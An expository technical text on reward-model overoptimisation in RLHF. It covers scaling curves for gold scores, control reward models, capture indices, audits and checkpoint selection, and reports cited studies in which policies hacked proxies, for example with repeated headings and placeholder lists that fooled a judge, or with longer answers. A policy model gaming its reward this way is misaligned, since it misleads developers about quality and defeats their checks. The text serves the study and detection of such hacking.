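Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve as the policy moves away from its starting point. They measured the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

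Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during much of training. They suggested this happens because, for small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change.

To find the peak for best-of-n, write the curve as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

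d = α / 2β.

Putting this value back into the curve gives a peak gold score of α² / 4β. (A caption in the paper gives α / 2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For example, let α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and the gold score has risen by 1 point. By the standard formula for best-of-n, this takes about 147 samples:

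| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first 16 samples, and going from 147 to 60,000 samples loses a third of the gain. The formula can overstate the KL divergence, but this doesn't affect the value of n at the peak, because Gao and colleagues used the same formula to fit the curve.

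The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β log d − β, so it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at d = 4.5, or a KL divergence of about 20. Lowering β to 0.35 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 41, so a slightly more robust proxy can allow much more training before the gold score starts to fall. The formula fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

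Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it at values up to 60,000, where it still fitted well. They found that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger. In reinforcement learning, α barely changes with proxy size, so almost all the benefit of a larger proxy comes from the lower β.

They attribute the gold score's eventual fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Ordinary noise, like that in the earlier variance example, would make the proxy overestimate the improvement, but the gold score would keep rising. If longer answers were better in the training data, however, the proxy may learn to reward length and continue to do so long after added length has stopped helping.

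A larger policy didn't make overoptimization worse. The 6B policy gained less than the 1.2B policy because it started from a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

A developer can't use these formulas with the proxy score alone, because finding α and β requires gold scores. Fitting the curve to control scores would only show where the control's score peaks, which may not be where quality peaks.

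### How more preference data moves the peak

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of labelled pairs. More data gave higher gold scores, and below about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance. But they found no clear rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed a rule for the peak itself.

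Aouad and colleagues used Nvidia's 70B Llama-3.3-Nemotron reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. The gold model and proxies came from different model families, whereas Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models. A 4B Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

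They found that the peak gold score rises roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of labelled pairs. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

The theory behind this starts from a simple model in which gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence, the gain in gold score can't exceed

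σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The expected best of m normal draws grows like √(2 log m), and both limits come from this fact. A KL budget of K lets the policy choose among roughly e^K responses, while M pairs contain information about at most 2M responses. Whichever number is smaller limits the gain.

With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the data term is log 201, or about 5.3, so the gain can't exceed 3.3 points. Allowing a KL divergence above 5.3 doesn't raise this limit, but ten times as many pairs would raise it to 3.9. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). By that rule, doubling the data adds about 0.7 to the budget, enough to double n in best-of-n.

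This adds a limit that depends on the amount of data to the earlier result, but doesn't replace its curve. Gao and colleagues held the data fixed at 90,000 pairs when they compared proxy sizes, so a stopping point from those experiments may be wrong for a much smaller or larger dataset. The new formula gives the maximum peak gold score, but not how quickly the score falls after the peak.

There is strong evidence that peak scores grow slowly with M, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. For the 0.6B proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and log M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. When about a third of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's choice, the fits explained only about 95–96% of the variation, and log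 M did slightly better for the smallest proxies.

Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the experiment can't separate the effects of more labels and more varied prompts. They tested best-of-n and a method that reweights existing responses, but trained no policies and used no human labels. The rule may not hold for reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to write responses that it would almost never have written before training.

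### What a falling score proves

In a gold experiment, the experimenters define a good response as one that the gold model scores highly, so a fall in the gold score means the responses have got worse by that definition. A control only estimates what people, or some other labeller, would prefer. When its score falls, the responses may have got worse, or the control may be misjudging a new style of response that people would like.

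A fall in the control score is evidence of hacking, but its strength depends on how often the score falls without hacking. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy is hacking its proxy. The control score falls in 80% of runs with hacking and 10% of runs without it. After seeing a fall, the developer should put the chance of hacking at about 77%. If the score fell in 40% of runs without hacking, the chance would rise only to about 46%.

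The same network can be a gold model in one experiment and a control in another. If the Nemotron model labels the pairs that train a proxy, it is the gold model for that proxy. If people label them and Nemotron only scores the policy's responses, it is a control, even though its weights and scores are the same. In a side experiment, Ramé and colleagues turned the WARM control into a gold model by having it label the training pairs.

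A gold model's scores are certain to be correct only within the experiment. Gao and colleagues describe the main limitation of their work as leaving out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They also warn that their results might not transfer to real preferences, because reward models can be strongly correlated with one another. It may be easier to train a proxy to match another neural network than to match people.

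Developers can still use a gold experiment to test a control before relying on it. They would train the proxy and the control on pairs labelled by the gold model, optimise a policy against the proxy, and check whether the control score starts to fall when the gold score does. This would show how well that kind of control detects hacking when the true reward is known, though it could do worse with human preferences.

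| Design | What it holds fixed | What it detects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-data twin | The labelling process and usually the pretrained model; only the labelled pairs differ | Errors that the proxy learned from its particular sample of pairs | The important errors differ between the two halves of the data |
| Gold reward model | The target, which is the gold model's own score | Any loss of quality as the gold model defines it, including errors common to all the proxies | The gold model's preferences are enough like people's for the results to carry over |
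| Control reward model | In WARM, the labelled pairs and the labeller; size and pretraining differ | Proxy errors that the control doesn't share, especially those due to the proxy's size or pretraining | The control stays reasonably accurate on the policy's new responses and doesn't share the error |

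## Reading proxy and control scores, and acting on them

Each checkpoint in a training run has an average proxy score and an average control score. To compare them, a developer has to put both on one scale. The two curves then show how much of the gain in proxy score also appears in the control score, and which checkpoint is worth keeping.

### One scale for both scores

Reward models' scores differ in spread as well as zero point, so a rise of 2 points may be large on one model and small on another.

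The usual remedy is to measure each model's gains in units of its own spread. The starting policy answers a fixed set of prompts, and both models score the answers. Every later average then becomes

z = (average score at the checkpoint − starting average) / starting standard deviation.

Suppose the starting responses average 2.0 on the proxy, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and 5.0 on the control, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A later checkpoint averages 5.0 on the proxy and 5.8 on the control. The proxy score has risen by 3.0, or 2.0 standard deviations, and the control score by 0.8, or 1.6 standard deviations, so the control score supports most of the improvement.

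A reward model can add a constant to all its scores for a given prompt. These constants cancel out when gains are calculated, but they inflate the standard deviation the gains are divided by. Suppose both models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, while the prompt constants have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.25 on the control. The overall standard deviations are then 1.41 and 1.03. If a policy improves by 1 point on both models, the gain is 0.71 standard deviations on the proxy and 0.97 on the control, a difference due entirely to the constants. It is safer to sample several responses per prompt and use the standard deviation around each prompt's own average.

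Gao and colleagues instead rescaled each proxy's scores so that its predicted preference probabilities fitted the gold model's as closely as possible. A developer without a gold model could rescale the proxy and control scores to fit held-out labelled pairs, so that a difference of 1 point implies the same odds on both models.

### Gap, plateau and fall

The gap is the proxy's gain minus the control's gain. It widens whenever the proxy rises faster than the control, even if both are still rising.

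When the control score plateaus while the proxy score keeps rising, further training brings no improvement that the control can detect. If both scores have levelled off, training has probably just converged. The control score can also plateau because the control gives nearly all good answers the same high score. A quick check is to score some answers from a much stronger model, which should get higher scores if the control has not reached this ceiling.

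A fall means that the control score drops below its earlier peak while the proxy score keeps rising. Of the three, this is the strongest evidence of hacking. If both scores fall, unstable training is more likely. A fall also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the control scores by 0.8 would change the gap, but the control would still peak at the same checkpoint.

### Why a widening gap is weak evidence

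Some gap appears even when the policy improves throughout. In the simple case described earlier, where the proxy score is true quality Q plus independent normal noise N, average quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts quality from the proxy:

Cov(Q, Q + N) / Var(Q + N) = Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N)).

Gao and colleagues prove this for normally distributed noise and show that it holds approximately for noise confined to a narrow range. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. When the proxy's gain grows from 2 points to 4, the gap therefore doubles from 1 to 2, even though the responses keep getting better.

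On the standardised scale, the ratio of the quality gain to the proxy gain is 0.71, which is the correlation between the proxy and quality. The proxy's standard deviation in this example is √2, or 1.41, so its 2-point rise is 1.41 standard deviations, while the 1-point rise in quality is 1 standard deviation.

The same reasoning works for a control that makes errors of its own. If proxy and control scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, selecting on the proxy until it rises by g standard deviations should raise the control by ρg standard deviations, so ordinary noise should produce a gap of (1 − ρ)g. A developer can measure ρ before training on the starting policy's responses, preferably among responses to the same prompt. With ρ = 0.71 and a proxy gain of 2, the expected gap is 0.58. An observed gap of 0.6 would be consistent with noise, but a gap of 1.5 would need another explanation.

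Noise of this kind can't produce a plateau or a fall, because the fraction is always positive, but rare, large errors can. For example, a proxy might measure quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the phrase. The phrase seldom appears among 16 responses, and best-of-16 raises quality by about 1.7 points. Best-of-100 raises it by about 2.3. With 5,000 responses, the phrase almost always appears, but only in a handful of them. Best-of-5,000 picks the best of that handful, so the gain drops to about 1.1.

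### An experiment where the gold score levelled off

The most thorough recent measurement of these curves comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. In economics, rent-seeking is earning money by gaming the rules instead of producing something of value. Wang and colleagues treat the policy as a firm and the proxy as its regulator, and they define three quantities:

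- The rent of a response is its standardised proxy score minus its standardised gold score.
- The capture index is 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain), with both gains measured from the starting policy. It is 0 if the gold score confirms the whole proxy gain, 1 if it confirms none of it, and above 1 if the gold score has fallen below where it started.
- The loss from peak, which they call deadweight loss, is the drop in the gold score from its highest point to the end of training.

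The capture index is computed only once the proxy has gained at least 0.25 standard deviations, because early in a run the proxy gain may be 0.05, and a random error of 0.03 in the gold score would then move the index by 0.6.

The policies and proxies came from three families of small open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a policy from each family on the same 100,000 conversations. Each policy generated two responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and two gold reward models with 8 billion parameters scored them. The response with the higher average gold score in each pair was labeled as preferred. This produced 111,515 training pairs, and every proxy was trained on some of them.

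All the scores were standardised using the pooled responses of the three starting policies, so every combination of policy and proxy was scored on the same scale.

The reinforcement learning experiments used only the Qwen and Llama models, in all four combinations of policy and proxy, with three runs of each. The two proxies were chosen to have the same accuracy on held-out pairs. Each run lasted 600 steps with a KL penalty of 0.005. Every 10 steps, the policy answered the same 500 prompts, and all the reward models scored the answers. A run took seven to nine hours on four A100 GPUs, so a university laboratory could repeat it.

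The proxy score rose steadily, while the gold score rose and then levelled off. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 and stayed flat. The capture index in that run went from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. At step 600, the averages for the four combinations were:

| Policy | Proxy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 |
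| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 |

Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score. This share depended more on the policy than on the proxy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker Llama starting policy, which they think limited how much real improvement training could produce.

The correlation rule gives a rough estimate of how much of this is ordinary noise. The two proxies correlated with the gold score at about 0.71, so noise alone would produce a capture index of about 0.29. Best-of-n came close, at 0.24 to 0.37 with a KL divergence of about 4. The final reinforcement learning policies were well above 0.29, which suggests that they had found errors that selecting from the starting policy's responses doesn't reach. The rule fails early in the runs, however, because the capture index was 0.07 at step 50, which means the first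 gains were more genuine than the rule predicts.

Although a large share of the proxy gain was unconfirmed, the policies hardly got worse, losing between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations from their peak. Wang and colleagues think the KL penalty prevented a collapse by limiting how far the policies could drift. Single runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007, and an exploratory run with a weaker one lost 0.067. This is only weak support for the explanation, since 0.067 is within the range of the main runs. The WARM policies also trained under a KL penalty, but their control scores still collapsed.

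### An experiment where the gold score fell

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a clear fall using prompted language models, rather than reward models, as both the proxy and the gold scorer. Each model judged whether a response met each item on a list of criteria, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. The proxy was GPT-4o-mini, and the gold scorer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

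They trained Qwen3 policies on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. Every 20 steps, both scorers graded the policy's answers to questions from another benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the results on the medical benchmark were:

| | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the gold peak, about step 240 | Still rising | 31.2% | Still widening |
| Late in training | 72% | About 28% | 44 points |

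On the science benchmark the gold score fell much further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves moving in opposite directions. They don't interpret the size of the gap between them, because one scorer may be stricter than the other. If Claude always scored answers 30 points too low, its whole curve would be 30 points lower, but that wouldn't make it fall while the proxy's curve rose.

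They point out that this argument doesn't cover a gold scorer whose errors change along with the policy. For instance, Claude might be biased against the style the policy was learning. They therefore looked at the individual criteria and the answers themselves. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of the medical criteria that Claude rejected, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%.

Both figures are shares of all the criteria graded, so the proxy's errors almost all favoured the policy. The late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which look organised but contain little, so hacking is a much better explanation than a quirk of Claude's.

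The method the paper is named after randomly leaves out some of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is always available to exploit. Leaving out about half raised the science policy's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4%, but hardly changed the peak. The ordinary run had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping it there would have given a higher gold score than the new method had by step 600.

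It isn't clear why the gold score fell in Yang and colleagues' study but only levelled off in Wang and colleagues'. Wang and colleagues used their gold models to label the proxies' training data, whereas GPT-4o-mini was not trained on Claude's verdicts. Yang and colleagues also tested on different benchmarks from the ones they trained on, and nearly all their results come from single runs.

### Reading a run and choosing a checkpoint

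Here is an invented run with four checkpoints. Both scores are standardised on the starting policy.

| Step | Proxy | Control | Gap | Capture index | Drop from control's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.3 |

At step 2,000, for example, the capture index is 1 − 0.9/1.8 = 0.50. If the proxy and control scores had a correlation of 0.7 at the start, ordinary noise would produce the index of 0.30 seen at step 1,000.

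The capture index covers the whole run, so it reacts slowly to recent changes. Calculating it for each stretch of training is more informative. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, the proxy gained 0.8 and the control 0.2, so 75% of the new proxy gain was unconfirmed. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the proxy gained another 0.6 while the control lost 0.3, for an index of 1.5. Judging by the control score, the last thousand steps did harm, which the final whole-run index of 0.75 does not show.

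The checkpoint to keep is step 2,000, where the control score is highest. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would keep step 3,000. One who stopped as soon as the gap between the two scores widened would keep step 1,000 and miss a further 0.2 gain in control score.

### Sampling error

This choice depends on differences of 0.2 and 0.3 not being sampling noise. Because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, the developer can check this by subtracting one checkpoint's control score from another's on each prompt and averaging the differences. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 1. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.045, so a difference of 0.2 is more than four standard errors. With 50 prompts, the standard error is 0.14, and steps 1,000 and 2,000 would be too close to tell apart.

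More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. A second run with a different random seed might peak at step 1,500. A developer needs several runs with each proxy to claim that one is better than another.

### The best-looking checkpoint is partly lucky

The highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high, which is usually called the winner's curse. If 16 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest average will be about 1.77 standard errors too high. That is 0.08 if the standard error is 0.045, and 0.25 if it is 0.14. Checkpoints that answer the same prompts share part of their error, which makes the bias smaller.

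The winner's curse can account for nearly all of an apparent gain. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint from each of 75 completed training runs. The chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by 1.33 percentage points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

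In these supervised runs, models learned from fixed examples and had no reward model to exploit. The final checkpoint is a sensible default in that setting, and Chang and colleagues couldn't show that any other way of choosing a checkpoint beat it. It is a poor default for a policy whose control score has fallen, as the science policy's did by 21 points.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. The final score overstated accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 items not used for selection removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

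A developer with 1,000 fixed prompts can choose the checkpoint on 500 of them and report its control score on the other 500. This corrects the reported gain but won't necessarily identify the best checkpoint. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that, on model leaderboards, correcting the winner's score reduces the inflation, but nearly tied models remain hard to rank. When two checkpoints are nearly tied, the earlier one is usually the better choice, because it has had less time to exploit the proxy.

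Testing on fresh prompts corrects for luck but not for a scorer's systematic errors. For example, *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, picks a checkpoint using questions that aren't in the training data, but it scores the answers with the same judge that supplied the training reward. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge's errors would do so on the new questions too. A control reward model reduces that problem, except for errors it shares with the proxy.

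### Stopping during the run or choosing afterwards

*Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using such scores. A developer can train for a fixed number of steps and then choose the best checkpoint, or stop once the score has failed to improve for some time (known as the patience) and go back to the best checkpoint.

Stopping early saves computing time but is riskier when the control score is noisy, because a short dip can look like the start of a fall. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests stopping if the reward rises while the win rate against the starting policy stalls for 200 steps or more, then returning to the last clean checkpoint and doubling the KL penalty. This rule of thumb has no experimental support. Applied to the gold scores above, it would have stopped the medical run of Yang and colleagues at about step 440. It would have stopped the first Qwen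 run of Wang and colleagues only at step 570 of 600, saving almost no computing time.

Some evidence suggests that stopping training at a warning sign works. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used its own detector of reward hacking, not a control reward model, to decide when to stop. With an ordinary reward model as the proxy, early stopping substantially improved the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and gave a better result than a KL penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, early stopping doesn't constrain the policy before the warning appears.

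### When the second scorer feeds the training

A second reward model that can detect hacking is no longer an independent check if its score is also used in the training reward. Training then reinforces whatever outputs raise that score, including those that exploit the second model's errors.

Wang and colleagues tested a limited version of this with random audits. They used the Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy and audited each training response with probability p. An unaudited response received its proxy score as usual. An audited one received

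gold score − F × max(0, rent − τ),

where F sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance. They set τ so that 90% of the starting policy's responses fell below it.

Suppose a response has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.8, so its rent is 1.2, and τ is 1.0. With F = 5, the fine is 1 and the response receives −0.2. With F = 50, the fine is 10 and it receives −9.2. If audits with F = 5 happen 20% of the time and audits with F = 50 happen 2% of the time, the expected fine is 0.2 either way. Simple economic models of punishment predict that the two should deter equally well.

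Because the gold scores were now part of training, Wang and colleagues no longer used them as the main measure of success. Instead, they used two of Google's Gemma 4 language models, a family unrelated to the policies, to compare the final policy's responses with the starting policy's on 300 prompts.

| Training reward | Responses audited | Fine multiplier F | Win rate over starting policy | Capture index |
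|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | None | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Gold score only | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |
| Lower of two proxy scores | None | – | 61.4% | 0.22 |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to the noise that large penalties add to training. When a few responses receive very large penalties, they dominate the update, and the policy learns little from the rest of the batch.

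The row for rare, severe audits shows why the outside judges were necessary. The capture index halved, from 0.41 to 0.20, which would normally suggest a large reduction in hacking, but the win rate according to the judges barely improved (67.2% against 66.6%).

Wang and colleagues also tried targeted audits, which checked a response whenever the Qwen proxy scored it much higher than a Llama proxy did. With these audits, the win rate reached 73.1%, but the gain per audit was about the same as with random audits. It was also harder to set the number of audits in advance. The threshold would have flagged 5% of the starting policy's responses, but the two proxies disagreed more as training went on, and the audit rate rose to about 8%. There was also a tentative sign that policies can adapt to predictable audits.

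The last row of the table shows a risk of turning a control into a second proxy. In those runs, the reward was the lower of the Qwen and Llama proxies' scores, so a response had to score well on both. The capture index fell to 0.22, and the gold score ended slightly higher than with one proxy. But the responses grew from 424 to 728 tokens on average, and the judges liked them less than those of the policy trained on one proxy. The size of the drop in win rate is uncertain because there were only two runs and their win rates differed noticeably.

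Every audit supplied a gold score, which a developer would not have. If the developer audited with the control instead, the policy would be rewarded for exploiting the control's mistakes. A developer who still wants to use the control in training needs a third scorer, kept out of both training and checkpoint selection, to find out whether using the control helped.

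## Why the control is larger and differently pretrained

A control reward model can't expose an error it shares with the proxy. Ramé and colleagues credited their control's ability to detect hacking to its larger size and separate pretraining. These two differences help in different ways, as a small extension of the earlier noise model shows.

### How shared errors hide hacking

Write u for the true quality of a response, e₁ for the proxy's error and e₂ for the control's error:

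proxy = u + e₁, control = u + e₂.

Assume that all three are normally distributed and that neither error is related to quality. When selection raises the average proxy score by one point, average quality rises by the same fraction as before, Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e₁)). The average control score rises by

(Var(u) + Cov(e₁, e₂)) / (Var(u) + Var(e₁)).

The covariance Cov(e₁, e₂) is positive when the two models tend to overrate the same responses.

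The proxy's unearned gain is the part of its gain that quality doesn't match. If the proxy's and control's errors are uncorrelated, the control score rises exactly as much as quality, so comparing the proxy's gain with the control's reveals all of the unearned gain. Otherwise, the comparison misses a share equal to Cov(e₁, e₂) / Var(e₁), which was one half in the earlier example of the split-data twin.

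The size of the control's own errors, Var(e₂), doesn't appear directly in these formulas. A noisy control still gives the right average if its errors are unrelated to the proxy's, though it needs more prompts to do so. But the covariance is the correlation between the errors multiplied by both standard deviations, so a control that makes smaller errors has less error to share. With the proxy's errors at a standard deviation of 1, some invented controls compare as follows:

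| Control | Standard deviation of its errors | Correlation with the proxy's errors | Unearned gain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, related pretraining | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger, related pretraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Same size, different pretraining | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Larger, different pretraining | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% |

The hope is that a larger model makes smaller errors and that different pretraining makes them less correlated with the proxy's.

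A developer can't check this from how well the proxy and control agree, because they agree when both score quality correctly and also when both make the same mistake. If quality and each model's errors have a variance of 1, the control's scores correlate with the proxy's at 0.5 when the errors are independent and at 0.75 when their covariance is 0.5. Choosing the control that agrees best with the proxy would therefore favour the one that misses more hacking. The earlier test for ordinary noise wouldn't help either, because the gap it predicts shrinks as the correlation rises.

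### Reward models from the same pretraining run

The best evidence on pretraining comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who built reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained Google's T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). All the runs used the same collection of web text, but none got through all of it, so each model saw a different sample. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size.

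The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test pairs. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The models came apart when one of them had to select responses. For each post, one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues then compared its score for that summary with the scores from models that shared its pretraining run and from models that didn't. Their averages give the following gains over a randomly chosen summary:

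| Size | Gain according to the selecting model | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At 770 million parameters, 8% of the selecting model's gain did not appear in the scores of models with the same pretraining, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining. A control with the same pretraining would therefore have shown less than a third of the gap that a differently pretrained one did. Even 26% may be too low, because all 25 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same preference labels.

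The difference persisted in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, the unconfirmed shares were 11% and 24%. On a second task, conversations with a helpful assistant, the difference narrowed from 14 percentage points in the smallest models to 8 in the largest. The choice of pretraining run may matter less in much larger models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked how well the reward models agreed during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries of each post from the policy and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, most when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower between models with different pretraining. Differently pretrained models therefore disagree most on the responses where a second opinion is most needed, though some of that disagreement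 may come from the control's own mistakes on unfamiliar text.

Averaging the scores of several reward models also reveals shared errors, because errors the models don't share partly cancel out. More of the errors cancelled when the models came from different pretraining runs. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model preferred a single model's choice to an unselected summary 85.3% of the time. That rose to 87.3% when five models from one pretraining run chose by average score, and to 90.0% when the five came from different runs.

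Eisenstein and colleagues add that the split-data twins of Bai and colleagues may have understated reward hacking, because they shared their pretraining data.

### Reward models from different families

Using a new random seed is a small change compared with choosing a model from another company. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama family with ones built on Google's Gemma family. Each reward model scored every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

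They then looked at words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", or with communion, such as "love" and "friends". Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In an earlier comparison of two models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

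To isolate the effect of pretraining, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data and settings. The difference between the families was largest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Larger datasets narrowed it further, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to overcome most of it. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

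The Llama and Gemma models' word probabilities showed the same leanings before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma chat models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and found the "Freedom" and "Love" difference in every one. The difference generally grew with model size, which suggests that a larger control from another family would keep some leanings of its own. However, this comparison used word probabilities and did not involve training reward models at the larger sizes.

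More preference data makes the control more accurate, but it also makes the control and the proxy agree more. This is a problem only where the labels are wrong, because both models then learn the same mistake more thoroughly.

These experiments show that model families differ, but they don't show which family is right, because there is no correct answer to what the greatest thing is. One-word answers also differ greatly from the summaries and conversations that policies usually write. If training against a Llama-based proxy leads a policy to talk about freedom and a Gemma-based control gives it a lower score, the gap may reflect a difference between the families that users don't care about.

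### What a larger control adds

The main argument for a larger control is that larger reward models are more accurate. In the T5 experiments, average accuracy on Reddit summaries rose from 65.8% at 220 million parameters to 69.3% at 770 million and 71.4% at 3 billion. A single reward model built on T5-XXL, the largest public version, reached 79.5%. On the assistant task, accuracy rose less, from 66.7% for the smallest models to 71.5% for T5-XXL. Bai and colleagues also concluded that larger reward models are more robust.

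Eisenstein and colleagues used the T5-XXL reward model to score policies trained against the smaller proxy reward models. The T5-XXL model came from a separate pretraining run and took no part in policy training. It therefore served as a control reward model, although the paper, which appeared a month before WARM, did not use that term. Like the WARM control, it learned from the same preference data as the proxies.

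Its average scores for policies trained against single proxies on Reddit summaries show what such a control can detect:

| KL penalty | 220-million proxy | 770-million proxy | 3-billion proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.79 | −0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | 1.43 | 1.73 |

Each entry comes from policies trained roughly to convergence. Going down a column, the penalty weakens and the policy moves further from its starting point. With the smallest proxy, the control score rose and then fell below its value under the strongest penalty. With the 770-million-parameter proxy it dipped slightly at the end, and with the 3-billion-parameter proxy it kept rising.

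The obvious explanation is that larger proxies are harder to exploit. But T5-XXL is also closer in size to the 3-billion-parameter proxy than to the smallest one, so it may share more of that proxy's errors and miss more of the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also had PaLM 2, a larger Google model that had not seen the preference data, compare the responses of policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward models. PaLM 2 found more hacking than T5-XXL did, which suggests that T5-XXL missed some. The researchers attribute the difference to the labels that T5-XXL shared with the proxies, a problem that making the control larger or pretraining it separately would not fix.

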